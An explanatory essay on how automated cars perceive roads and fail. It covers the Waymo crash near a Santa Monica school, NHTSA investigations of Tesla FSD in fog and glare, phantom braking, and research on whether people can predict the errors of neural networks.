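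Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car hit the girl at under 6 mph (10 km/h). The company says its peer-reviewed model predicts that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The energy of an impact rises with the square of the speed, so at 6 mph it is less than a fifth of what it would be at 14 mph.

The SUV hid the girl from the car's sensors just as it would have hidden her from a driver. Waymo says the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge. The car's advantage over the modelled human therefore came from reacting faster, and perhaps braking harder, once she appeared.

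It is still unclear whether a careful driver would already have been going slower. *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2026) separates a driver's ability to stay out of a conflict from the response once a conflict has begun. It studies only the response, using a model of an unimpaired human with eyes on the conflict. The 14 mph figure has the same limit, because it assumes that the human arrives in the same situation as the car. A person who had noticed the school, the queue and the time of day might have slowed down before any child was visible.

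NHTSA is investigating whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" so close to a school at drop-off time. The agency mentions other children nearby, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. The car was well below the 25 mph speed limit at the point of impact, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, a distance a car covers in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably over the limit moments before the crash. The NTSB's preliminary account does not give the car's speed inside the school zone.

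A rough calculation shows how much the approach speed matters. Steady braking over a given distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount, whatever the starting speed. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 253 (289 minus 36), which is the square of 15.9. The same braking would have stopped a car travelling at 15 mph before it reached the girl, if she had appeared at the same distance ahead. The modelled human slows only from 17 to 14 mph, and would have had to approach at roughly 10 mph to stop in time, or slightly faster, since a slower car also covers less ground before the driver reacts. A driver passing the queue at 10 mph would have done better than the Waymo, and one passing at the legal 25 mph would have done far worse.

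Waymo has since adopted a newer model of human driving, developed in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026). Four of the paper's seven authors work at Waymo. According to a press report, *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026), the new model can reproduce what a human driver does before a crash, which the older model behind the 14 mph figure could not. It might therefore be better suited to the question about approach speed.

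Both federal investigations were still open in June 2026. NHTSA asked Waymo how its cars detect school zones, children and groups of children, but the public copy of Waymo's reply leaves the answers blank. Anyone trying to predict these cars near a school can expect them to react quickly to a child who steps out, but can't tell from the public record how much they slow down when a child might step out.

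### When a correct reaction looks like a fault

The girl in Santa Monica became visible to the car and to any human onlooker at about the same moment, but on a dark road the car may detect a hazard first. Suppose our driver is on the motorway at night, travelling at 100 km/h on low beams, and a roll of dark carpet lies in her lane. A car with lidar detects the carpet early enough to begin braking gently at 129 metres, as in the truck example. By Schoettle's figures, she cannot see the carpet until it is 75 metres away, so the car brakes for about 2.2 seconds before she can see why.

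She would do much worse driving the car herself. With the faster of Schoettle's human reaction times and hard braking on a dry road, she would need about 94 metres to stop, and she would hit the carpet at a little over 60 km/h.

But to the driver, those 2.2 seconds feel just like phantom braking. The car slows although the road ahead looks empty, and traffic may be coming up behind her. If she decides after one second that the car has made a mistake, she can press the accelerator, which overrides the braking in many cars. If she then holds her speed at 89 km/h, the carpet comes into view at 75 metres. She takes 1.6 seconds to react, brakes as hard as the road allows, and hits the carpet at about 28 km/h, whereas the car would have stopped in time if she had done nothing.

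The car's wide field of view can cause the same problem with steering. If the car edges left because a motorcycle is coming up on the right, in the driver's blind spot, she may feel the car drift and see no reason for it. If she corrects the drift, she steers towards the motorcycle.

In both cases she wrongly assumes, like most people in the robot experiments, that the machine perceives what she does. Even if she knows that it sometimes sees better than she does, she can't tell whether it is right this time. She can't learn this from the crash statistics either, most of which describe driverless Waymos, which use lidar and radar, while she may be supervising a car that has only cameras.

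Experience may not correct her either. Suppose that in one year her car brakes ten times for no reason she can see. Seven of these are false alarms, and three are responses to real hazards, such as a deer at the edge of the road. If she overrides the car every time, the three hazards will probably stay out of her way, and she will drive past without knowing they were there. All ten events will look to her like false alarms, so she will learn to override the car even though it was right three times out of ten. Unless a display shows her the hazards, she will discover her mistake only through a collision or a near miss.

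Drivers behind an automated car face a similar problem, since they have to stop in time even though they can't see what it is braking for. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles hit Waymos from behind 40 per cent less often than they hit human-driven cars, which is not what one would expect if the Waymos' reactions often caught following drivers out. The Waymos hit the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often, so the cars have reduced their own errors much more than those of the people following them. In the more serious rear-end crashes that Jang examined, which cover several companies, the driverless vehicle ran into the other about once for every eight times that another vehicle ran into it. Jang cautions that abrupt braking could account for part of this imbalance, though the data gave no sign of it.

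These records cannot show how often a supervising driver cancels a correct reaction, because a driverless car has nobody at the wheel. The carpet example shows only that a driver has the time and the means to do so. To find out how often drivers do it, experimenters could have a car brake on a dark test track, sometimes for a soft obstacle beyond the reach of the headlights and sometimes for nothing. If drivers overrode the braking equally often in both cases, they would be unable to tell when the car had seen something they couldn't see from when it had made a mistake. The drivers would have to believe that either was possible, because anyone who knew there was an obstacle would let the car brake.

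## Where does the car see worse than a person?

A driver may also wrongly trust the car to react to something in plain view, because its perception system sometimes misses what any person would notice. Low sun can wash out the camera image. The object ahead may be unlike anything in the training data, or the network may mistake a picture of a pedestrian for a real one. A car can also detect every object in a scene but misjudge what they mean together. Poor visibility is the easiest of these problems for a driver to foresee, since she can look at the weather, but what she sees is only a rough guide to what the camera captures.

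### Glare, fog and dust

A camera measures the light that reaches each pixel, up to a maximum. When low sun shines into the lens, the pixels around the sun reach that maximum, so the camera records the same value for a white truck there as for the bright sky behind it. Later processing can't separate the two in that image. The lens also scatters sunlight across the rest of the image, which reduces contrast there.

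In fog, contrast falls with distance. An object at distance *d* keeps approximately e^(−3*d*/*V*) of its contrast, where *V* is the visibility. In the motorway example, the car should start braking at 129 metres. If visibility is 200 metres, a truck at that distance keeps about 14 per cent of its contrast. A person can still make out the truck, but a detector trained mostly on clear days may score it below the threshold.

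The driver can lower the sun visor or move her head, but the cameras are fixed. Dust on one camera may not affect her view.

A car can also carry software that recognises a poor image and warns the driver. This is difficult because the software has to work out from the image that something may be missing from it. A foggy picture of an empty road may look almost the same as one with a truck hidden in it, so the software has to rely on general signs of poor visibility, such as low contrast. Drivers will learn to ignore the software if it warns too readily, but if it warns too rarely, the car will fail without alerting them.

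### The investigation of Tesla's warnings

Tesla built software of this kind when it began dropping radar in mid-2021, leaving Full Self-Driving (FSD) to rely on cameras alone. In October 2024, after four crashes, NHTSA began investigating how FSD performs in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. An engineering analysis is often the last step before a recall, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, which killed one person and injured another.

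In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave an alert only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. At 100 km/h, our driver needs about 106 metres to react and brake hard for the stopped truck, so an alert would have to reach her at least 3.8 seconds before the car would otherwise reach the truck.

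The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, on CarComplaints.com, a 2021 Model Y hit a pedestrian. Tesla filed its crash report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the warning software the next day. The company concluded that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla did not claim an effect on the other six, and "affected" could simply mean that the driver would have been alerted earlier. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

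The true number of crashes may be higher. Tesla described gaps in its data and labelling that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting, and the agency is also examining six more recent incidents. Even a complete count would not show whether FSD crashes more often than people do in fog or glare, because the comparison also requires the distance FSD has driven in those conditions.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 numbered requests in its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency asks how long the software takes to recognise poor visibility once it comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long the driver has before the system disengages. It also asks which poor-visibility conditions the software cannot recognise. An honest answer to that last question would be the closest thing to a list of silent failures, though it could include only those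 Tesla knows about.

In its letter, NHTSA adds that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions were impairing FSD, or that it was up to them to intervene. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and the agency asks why. It also asks whether 15 public statements are accurate. One is Elon Musk's reply to a post saying that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that it "can operate in all conditions".

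In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla described a "direct photon-counting" capability that, in NHTSA's summary, eliminates the loss of performance caused by glare. The name suggests that the network works from the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture. That could recover detail lost in processing, but not a truck in pixels that had already reached their maximum, and it would do little about thick dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla for test results and for its view on whether the feature would have helped in each crash.

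Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. The investigation was still open in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

### Objects that were rare in training

Even when the camera records an object clearly on a clear day, the network may miss it because its training included few examples of that kind of object. CODA, a public test set released in 2022, contains 1,500 real road scenes with unusual objects such as animals and debris, most of which a person would spot easily. The standard detectors tested on CODA had learned from large collections of driving images, but none scored above 12.8 per cent for recall, the share of objects found, averaged over looser and stricter rules about how closely the detector's box must fit the object.

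That result is a historical baseline from detectors that date from 2022 or earlier and worked on single images. Current cars use video from several cameras and often also map occupied space. Makers rarely publish comparable figures for the cars they sell.

Release notes give some idea of where a system has had trouble, because a driver who reads that a new version detects chains better can infer that earlier versions missed some. In its notes for Full Self-Driving v15, which reached its first users in November 2026, Tesla claims better detection of small animals, road debris, chains, potholes and deep standing water, and a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions (Teslarati, *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins*, 2026). The notes include no test results. Musk has also said the cameras have particular difficulty with small animals on dark roads, according to *Teslas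 robottaxi under lupp*, an article on the Swedish business site Dagens PS.

More sensors do not remove the problem. In May 2025 Waymo, whose cars have cameras, radar and lidar, recalled about 1,200 of them because they could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. Neighbouring lidar beams can be almost 9 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so a chain a centimetre or two thick may return very few points. A person who sees something hanging between two posts knows that the way is closed.

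### Pictures, reflections and phantom braking

The opposite error is to detect something that isn't there. In 2020, researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel projected an image of a pedestrian onto the road in front of a Tesla using Autopilot, and the car slowed down. They also inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard for about half a second, and the car stopped. A person can usually tell that a projected figure is just light on the road. The Tesla also had a forward radar, which should have detected nobody there, but a second sensor helps only if the software uses it to check the first.

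Reflections and lights can mislead a network even when researchers haven't set them up to do so. In 2021 a Tesla owner filmed his car's screen showing a low yellow moon over the road as an amber traffic light.

Drivers report phantom braking more than any other form of this error. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closes an investigation the agency opened in February 2022 into 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022. It counts reports about some 25,900 individual cars, or 3.7 per cent of those investigated. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with no vehicle ahead in their lane. Many said it happened in sunshine, with shadows on the road.

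Slowing by 15 mph in two seconds, the middle of that range, is a deceleration of about 3.4 metres per second squared. This is close to the comfortable braking that the car in the motorway example uses for a real truck, so a driver could not tell from the force of the braking whether there was a truck ahead. A shadow might cause the false braking by producing the same features in the network as the dark gap beneath a vehicle, though the agency did not establish this.

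Drivers usually cancelled the braking by pressing the accelerator. NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case without requiring action from Tesla because the demonstrated hazard was low. It noted that this was not a finding that no defect exists. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla had released software updates aimed at the problem in early 2022. Some of the decline may reflect less publicity, because complaints had risen around recalls and news coverage. The cars in this investigation did not come to a complete stop, unlike the two Teslas that were standing still on highways when other vehicles hit them in October 2025.

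A stricter detection threshold reduces phantom braking but makes the car miss more objects. In its July 2026 letter, NHTSA therefore asks Tesla to detail every change since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and any rise in missed detections that followed. A driver who notices that her car has stopped braking for shadows may think it now sees better in general, when Tesla may only have made the threshold stricter.

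### Scenes whose meaning the car misses

In December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards, at an angle across two lanes. A driverless Waymo hit the pickup, and a second Waymo hit it a few minutes later. Waymo said its software had predicted the pickup's movement wrongly because of the odd angle between the two vehicles. The cars had detected the pickup, and their lidar could measure its distance to within centimetres, but their software did not account for the fact that a towed vehicle goes where the tow truck goes.

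Similar failures may lie behind some of the traffic violations in PE25012, the NHTSA investigation that includes the red-light complaints. It covers 2.9 million Teslas and more than 50 reports, according to CNA's *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers*. Most of the behaviour occurs at intersections, but the investigation also covers driving beside opposing lanes and approaching railroad crossings. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), the agency will assess whether FSD can "accurately detect and appropriately respond to" signals, signs and lane markings. A car can detect a lane marking correctly and still drive on the wrong side of it, but nobody has established how many of the reports involve this kind of error. It is also unclear whether detection or response failed in Waymo's difficulties with stopped school buses, or when a Tesla drove through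 a coned-off freeway closure in October 2026, although investigators have not confirmed that the Tesla's FSD was on.

*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) shows unusually clearly the difference between seeing objects and understanding them. In the September 2026 experiment, four general-purpose vision-language models (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and xAI's Grok 4.6) tried to drive a real Toyota Corolla round a 127-metre course marked by cones in a car park. Each model used camera images to choose the steering and speed, while a human sat with a foot over the brake. Each had up to three attempts, but only Astra finished. It did so on its second attempt, taking almost five minutes over a course that a person could drive in well under one.

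In 8 of the 11 attempts, the model misread the cone boundary at the first turn. Both lines of cones were visible in the images, but the model mistook the first diagonal line for the other edge of the lane. Sol steered by the colours of the cones, as if green meant left and red meant right, although the colours meant nothing. After its second attempt, it correctly identified this mistake, and at the start of the third it stated that it would ignore colour. It then drove straight ahead and left the course at the same place.

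These models are not production driving systems. They were slow to respond and probably had no special training in driving, and the modified car could not turn tightly. Ramabadran and colleagues also ran only one trial per model, and the attempts within a trial are not independent, because the model kept its memory of earlier ones. So the 8 in 11 figure can't be used to estimate how often a car on sale would misread roadworks. But the result shows that a network can get the lane wrong even with every cone in its image, for a reason that a person watching would be unlikely to guess.

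### Cameras alone, or radar and lidar as well

In a post quoted by Jalopnik, Musk wrote that people drive with eyes and biological neural networks, so cameras and artificial neural networks should be able to do the same. He also argued that radar began to add more noise than information once Tesla's vision software became good enough. In an exchange with a journalist from Electrek (2026), he said that cameras alone would probably be safer than cameras with radar.

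The argument about noise is stronger than it may sound. In an invented example, a camera system misses 1 in 1,000 stopped vehicles and brakes for nothing once in 10,000 kilometres, a radar misses 20 in 1,000 and raises ten false alarms over the same distance, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Stopped vehicles missed | False braking per 10,000 km |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
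| Brake if either detects something | 1 in 50,000 | 11 |
| Brake only if both do | about 21 in 1,000 | almost none |

Adding the radar makes the car worse in one respect under either rule. Ordinary car radar raises false alarms because it measures angles too poorly to reliably tell a bridge or an overhead sign from a vehicle in the lane. Engineers have often programmed the car to ignore radar echoes from stationary objects when it is moving fast, but this also makes it ignore the echo from a stopped truck.

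But a system does not have to use a fixed rule. It can give more weight to the radar in fog, when the camera is unreliable, and less under a bridge. If it weighed the two correctly, it would do no worse than the camera alone, since it could always ignore the radar. Musk's argument is therefore about how well engineers can do this in practice and how good the radar is. InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic* reports that Musk was most frustrated at the time with the radar's quality and believed a high-resolution unit would improve the system. Electrek replies that such radar is now widely available.

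The main argument for adding sensors is that different types fail in different conditions. Radar waves pass through fog and dust with little loss, and sun glare does not affect them. Fog and dust also scatter lidar's laser light, so Jalopnik is too generous in making the same claim for lidar. Lidar helps more with glare, darkness and flat pictures that a camera could mistake for real scenes.

The evidence from Tesla's cars is mixed. NHTSA found that some of the complaint and field data on phantom braking coincided with the switch to cameras alone, whereas Musk's argument predicts less phantom braking without radar. But complaints later almost disappeared without any return to radar, so better software may have been enough to fix that problem. The nine poor-visibility crashes are consistent with the case for radar, but nobody has shown that radar would have prevented them.

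A better test would compare the same cars with and without radar in fog, glare and dust. NHTSA has asked Tesla for any validation work it did in poor visibility before or after the 2021 switch, and for comparisons between configurations. It has also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of cameras. The title suggests that radar helped, but the contents are not public.

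### Human-like sensors and human-like errors

If a car drives by cameras alone, a driver can only partly predict its mistakes from those a person would make. When dense fog hides a truck, both she and the car will miss it, because neither has the information. But in most daylight scenes the truck is plainly visible both to her and in the camera image. Any error must then come from what the network does with the image, and she can't predict that from knowing that the car's sensor is like her eyes.

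Musk's comparison with eyes has the same gap. It shows that images contain enough information for driving if something as capable as a human brain interprets them, but not that a particular network interprets them as well or in the same way. The moon and an amber light are both small, round and yellow, and a network that relies on those features will confuse them, while a person also notices that the moon isn't attached to anything. Training on human driving makes the network more likely to act as people did in the recorded scenes, but the network can do so using different cues, and the difference may show only when the cues disagree. Researchers have measured how far human and machine errors overlap in image-recognition tests.

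A supervising driver naturally pays most attention when she finds the road difficult, but the car can also fail on roads she finds easy. The false braking often happened on sunny highways, and the cone course was in an empty car park. In 2024, when NHTSA opened its investigation of the Waymo collisions with gates and chains, it noted that several involved clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid.

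Easy scenes are also far more common. Suppose a car makes one serious error per 1,000 kilometres in fog and one per 100,000 kilometres in clear weather, and its driver covers 200 clear kilometres for every foggy one. Fog is then a hundred times as dangerous per kilometre, so she is right to watch more closely in it. But two thirds of the car's serious errors will still happen in clear weather, when she has no particular reason to expect one.

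## Can people guess what a machine will fail to see?

People can foresee mistakes they wouldn't make themselves. Someone with normal colour vision can predict that a colour-blind friend will mix up ripe and unripe tomatoes. So whether a driver can foresee her car's network failing in scenes she sees perfectly well is a separate question from whether she and the network fail on the same scenes. The friend is easy to predict because a short rule describes what he confuses, but the driver has no such rule for the network.

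### Measuring shared errors

Error consistency, the measure of shared errors, has a simple formula. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted it from Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare how people answer the same questions. The calculation begins with observed agreement, the share of scenes in which both observers are right or both are wrong. Two good observers agree often even if their errors are unrelated, simply because both are usually right. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂, the agreement to expect by chance is

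expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Kappa (κ) is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 0 means the two observers' errors overlap as much as expected by chance, and 1 means they err on exactly the same scenes. A negative value means they share fewer errors than expected by chance.

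In a hypothetical case, a driver and her car each judge 1,000 scenes and each get 950 right. They are both right or both wrong on 930 scenes. The agreement expected by chance is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so κ is 0.025 / 0.095, or about 0.26. In the other 70 scenes, only one of them is wrong. Because each made 50 errors in total, 35 of these errors are the car's and 35 are the driver's, so the car shares only 15 of its 50 errors with the driver. The table compares this case with the two extremes, keeping both accuracies at 95 per cent.

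| κ | Car errors the driver shares | Car errors where she is right | Car's error rate where she is wrong | Car's error rate where she is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 of 50 | 47.5 of 50 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.26 | 15 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 30% | 3.7% |
| 1 | 50 of 50 | none | 100% | 0% |

A driver is a more useful supervisor when her errors overlap less with the car's. At a κ of 0.26, she sees correctly in 35 of the 50 scenes that the car gets wrong, so she has the information to catch 70 per cent of its errors. At a κ of 1, she could catch none because she would miss the same trucks.

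But low overlap also makes her own sense of difficulty a poor warning. Suppose that the scenes she gets wrong are also the ones she finds hard, and that she watches the car closely only in those. The car errs eight times as often in them as in the rest, so her difficulty does tell her something. Still, 35 of the car's 50 errors come in scenes that she finds easy, while she is watching less closely. At a κ of 0, difficulty would tell her nothing at all. (Real drivers also find some scenes hard and judge them correctly, which this example leaves out.)

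A person who has the information to catch an error may still fail to catch it in time. The driver on the motorway could see the stopped truck clearly but had only 0.8 seconds to react.

When a car is much more accurate than the driver, κ can be low even if she also misjudges every scene the car gets wrong. If the car got 990 of 1,000 scenes right and its ten errors were all among the driver's 50, κ would be only 0.32, because her other 40 errors count as disagreement. A low κ between observers of unequal accuracy therefore has to be read together with the raw counts.

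### People and networks on the same pictures

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to an earlier experiment in which ten people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and assigned it to one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. Some pictures combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example a cat with elephant skin. The 16 networks were standard ones trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

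On these mixed pictures, κ averaged 0.331 between one person and another. Between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network, it was 0.068, little above chance. AlexNet, a much less accurate network from 2012, scored 0.080, so greater accuracy had not made the errors more like people's. κ was also close to zero for line drawings. On silhouettes, however, the more accurate networks erred more like people. On ordinary photographs they erred less like people, though Geirhos and colleagues had only two human observers for that comparison.

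The networks agreed with each other far more than people did. ResNet-50 and CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, had a κ of 0.711 on the mixed pictures. Geirhos and colleagues note that combining several networks is therefore less useful, because they tend to fail on the same pictures. A second network of the same kind might catch few of a car's errors. On these figures, an attentive human supervisor would be a better check.

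Human drivers predict each other well, even though any two people share only some of their errors. This is probably because drivers who are looking at the road seldom fail to recognise a truck, so it hardly matters whether their errors match.

These results are dated, since the networks are from 2020 or earlier. The networks also labelled single objects in still pictures, many of them deliberately odd, whereas a car detects many objects in video. Newer kinds of network make somewhat more human-like mistakes. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) tested three families of network on a public collection of human responses to distorted photographs. Convolutional networks, like the detector described earlier, build up an image from small patches. Vision transformers compare patches from all over the image, and vision-language models learn from images paired with text.

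The photographs were blurred, noisy, low in contrast or distorted in other ways, in 65 combinations of type and strength. Strengths of blur and noise can't be compared directly, so Xu and colleagues graded each combination by how much it lowered average human accuracy. They measured the drop on a scale that stretches differences near 0 and 100 per cent, then divided it by the spread of human scores on undistorted images. The combinations fell into four groups: about as easy as normal, moderately harder, much harder, and so degraded that people could only guess. Xu and colleagues left the last group out of the comparison with networks because shared errors are uninformative when everyone is guessing.

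The study describes these groups as degrees of being "out of distribution", which usually means unlike the training data but here means hard for people to recognise. The polished tanker that mirrors the sky might count as easy on this scale, since a person could recognise it at once, even if the network's training data included nothing like it. The study therefore shows how human and machine errors compare as pictures get harder to see, which is closer to the problem of fog than to that of rare objects.

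Vision-language models erred most like people overall. On moderately hard pictures, convolutional networks erred more like people than vision transformers did, but on much harder ones vision transformers were closer to people. Under heavy blur and noise, κ between convolutional networks and people came close to zero. Convolutional networks' errors matched people's better under low contrast, the distortion most like fog. This fits the earlier point that a driver can best foresee a camera's failures when fog hides the same truck from both of them.

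Xu and colleagues also measured how often two observers gave the same wrong answer when both got a picture wrong. On moderately hard pictures, several models shared people's wrong answers nearly as often as two people shared each other's. The specific mistake matters on the road because a car may slow for a cyclist it mistakes for a pedestrian, but perhaps not for one it mistakes for a signpost.

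For almost every model, though, κ between the model and people was lower than κ between people. Only four people judged each combination of distortion and strength, so the exact rankings deserve less weight than this general gap. The rankings still suggest that if a software update replaces one kind of network with another, it may change which errors the driver shares with her car, and she would have no way of noticing.

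### Guessing what fooled the machine

Low overlap would matter less if people could work out how a network sees. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this with pictures that other researchers had made to fool networks. Some were abstract patterns that a network labelled as familiar objects, such as a golden blob labelled as a bagel. Others were photographs with a small altered patch, or computer models of objects with an altered surface, such as an orange that a network labelled as a power drill.

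Zhou and Firestone told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes "gives surprising answers". They showed participants pictures, said that these had led to the surprising answers, and asked them to guess what the machine had said. They varied the pictures and the answer choices across eight experiments with 1,800 people in total. In Experiment 3b, participants heard nothing about a machine and chose the best label for each picture.

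Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of people who matched the machine more often than chance, which was between 81 and 98 per cent. They concluded that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines classify images, including images that fool the machines. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) calculated from the same data how often people matched the machine on average, which gives a very different impression.

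| Experiment | What people chose between | People above chance | Average match | Match by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | machine's label or a random one, for a pattern | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| 2 | machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| 3a | 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| 3b | 48 labels, with no mention of a machine | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| 4 | eight pictures resembling television static, for one label | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
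| 5 | nine other digits, for an altered digit | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| 6 | two labels, for a photograph with an altered patch | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| 7 | two labels, for an altered object | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The gap between scoring above chance and agreeing with the machine is widest in experiments 3a and 3b. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, a person guessing at random will match the machine once on average. Anyone with two or more matches therefore counted as above chance, as did half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that this rule would put 45 per cent of random guessers above chance. None of the 335 real participants matched the machine on as many as half the pictures.

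A few pictures also accounted for much of the agreement between people and the network. One that the network called a chain-link fence did look like one, but people were at or below chance on 21 of the 48 pictures. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that for many of the others, people were using a rough resemblance to rule out the wrong labels. They tested this with ten of the pictures, including one of a glowing orange curve that the network had labelled a volcano with over 99 per cent confidence. When the other three labels came at random from Zhou and Firestone's set, people matched the network on 49.8 per cent of the pictures. When the other labels shared the picture's obvious feature (for the orange curve, a lighter, a missile and a table lamp), people matched it on 28.5 per cent, where chance was 25 per cent.

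The reply also tested people on new static-like pictures, and they did no better than chance. The last experiment used twenty pictures that each fooled at least nine of ten networks. Any two of the networks agreed more than 90 per cent of the time, but people given similar-looking alternatives chose the networks' label less often than chance would predict.

The reply's own figures put people above chance in every one of the original experiments, so it does not show that they have no insight at all. People also got better at the static pictures as they went along, which suggests that practice helps. eLife, the journal that published Dujmović and colleagues, lists Firestone, whose work they criticised, among the reviewers. The two papers differ mainly in what they conclude about human and machine vision from a modest result. For a driver, it matters more that the effect nearly disappeared once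 the wrong labels also resembled the picture.

Zhou and Firestone have a good explanation for why people do as well as they do. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. A network has to choose the best label from its list, and when people also have to choose from given labels, they often see the resemblance too. Zhou and Firestone concede that people would probably not have come up with the machine's answers without seeing some options first.

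### Why the road is harder

A driver has none of the help these participants had. The participants knew the machine had given a surprising answer to every picture, so they only had to work out which one. For a driver, the hard part is knowing that the car will miss this truck after detecting the last several hundred. She also has no list of possible answers, and in many of the failures that matter most, the car detects nothing, instead of mistaking the truck for something else. The pictures also contained a visible pattern or patch that somebody had added to cause the error, whereas a stopped truck whose detection score stays below the threshold may look entirely normal.

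Because failures are rare, even good guesses about them are nearly useless. Suppose, generously, that the driver could tell the car's misses from its detections as well as people told the machine's label from a random one in the first experiment. She would then predict 74 per cent of the misses and wrongly predict a miss for 26 per cent of the stopped vehicles the car detects. If the car misses one stopped vehicle in 1,000, it will miss 100 out of 100,000. She would foresee 74 of those misses and raise about 26,000 false alarms, so roughly one in 350 of her predicted misses would be right.

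A driver's warnings could be right much more often in conditions where failures are common. If the car missed one vehicle in five in thick dust, a driver with the same skill would be right in about 42 per cent of her warnings. This is a reason to tell drivers about conditions in which the car often fails, even though nobody can tell them which individual trucks it will miss.

### Learning what a robot can see

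Thellman and Ziemke's 2020 experiments tested prediction more directly, because participants had to anticipate what a robot would do next. Across the experiments, 155 people watched videos in which Pepper, a humanoid robot, saw someone put a ball into one of two containers. Someone then drew a curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball to the other container. When the robot had to point to the ball, an eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms the viewer looked at first. Looking first at the arm on the side of the original container meant the viewer expected the robot to have missed the move.

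With an opaque curtain, 11 of the 13 people whose eyes gave a prediction expected the robot to have missed the move, as a person would. With a transparent curtain, four of ten expected this, so there was no clear tendency either way. In another version, the containers made distinctive noises behind an opaque curtain. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that all eight people who made a prediction expected the robot to work out the ball's new place from the sounds, which is a fairly advanced human skill. (The results section names the arm that would imply the opposite, apparently by mistake.)

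The robot in the videos could not see, so the researchers could choose what it appeared to see. In the third experiment, one group watched it point correctly despite the opaque curtain, and the other watched it fail behind the transparent one. At first only 26 per cent of predictions were right, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing, because people assumed it saw as humans do. After they had seen the robot respond once, 64 per cent of their predictions were right, rising to between 69 and 75 per cent over the next three trials.

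Telling people in advance worked less well. In the fourth experiment, one group read a sentence before each video, such as one saying that this robot could see through things that are opaque to humans. This group predicted correctly 63 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent for a group that read nothing. If the sentences had no effect, a difference this large would still occur about one time in ten. Of the three sentences, only the one about seeing through opaque things clearly helped, raising accuracy by 42 percentage points.

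Thellman and Ziemke take this to mean that verbal information might not help much, but the data are too limited to settle the question. Only about 38 per cent of viewers gave a usable glance in a typical trial, so the comparison rests on 74 predictions, and a moderately helpful sentence could easily have shown no clear effect. Participants also had to take in a different description before each of the three videos, whereas a car's owner needs to learn about only one car.

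The learning result is more encouraging, but the robot was much easier to learn about than a car because its sight followed a single rule, and every trial illustrated that rule. If a car misses one in 1,000 stopped vehicles and its driver comes up behind five a day, she would wait 200 days on average to see the first miss. She would then have one example and no way to tell whether the cause was the vehicle's colour, the angle of the sun or something she could not see.

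### Predictions about vehicles

Researchers from the same group have also studied what people expect of road vehicles. In *In the Eyes of the Beheld*, Thellman, Pettersson and colleagues (2023) asked whether people think self-driving cars see what human drivers see. In *Will It Yield*, Thellman, Marsja and colleagues (2023) showed people videos of pedestrians and cyclists crossing paths with an automated shuttle bus. The viewers imagined being the pedestrian or cyclist and judged whether the bus would stop safely.

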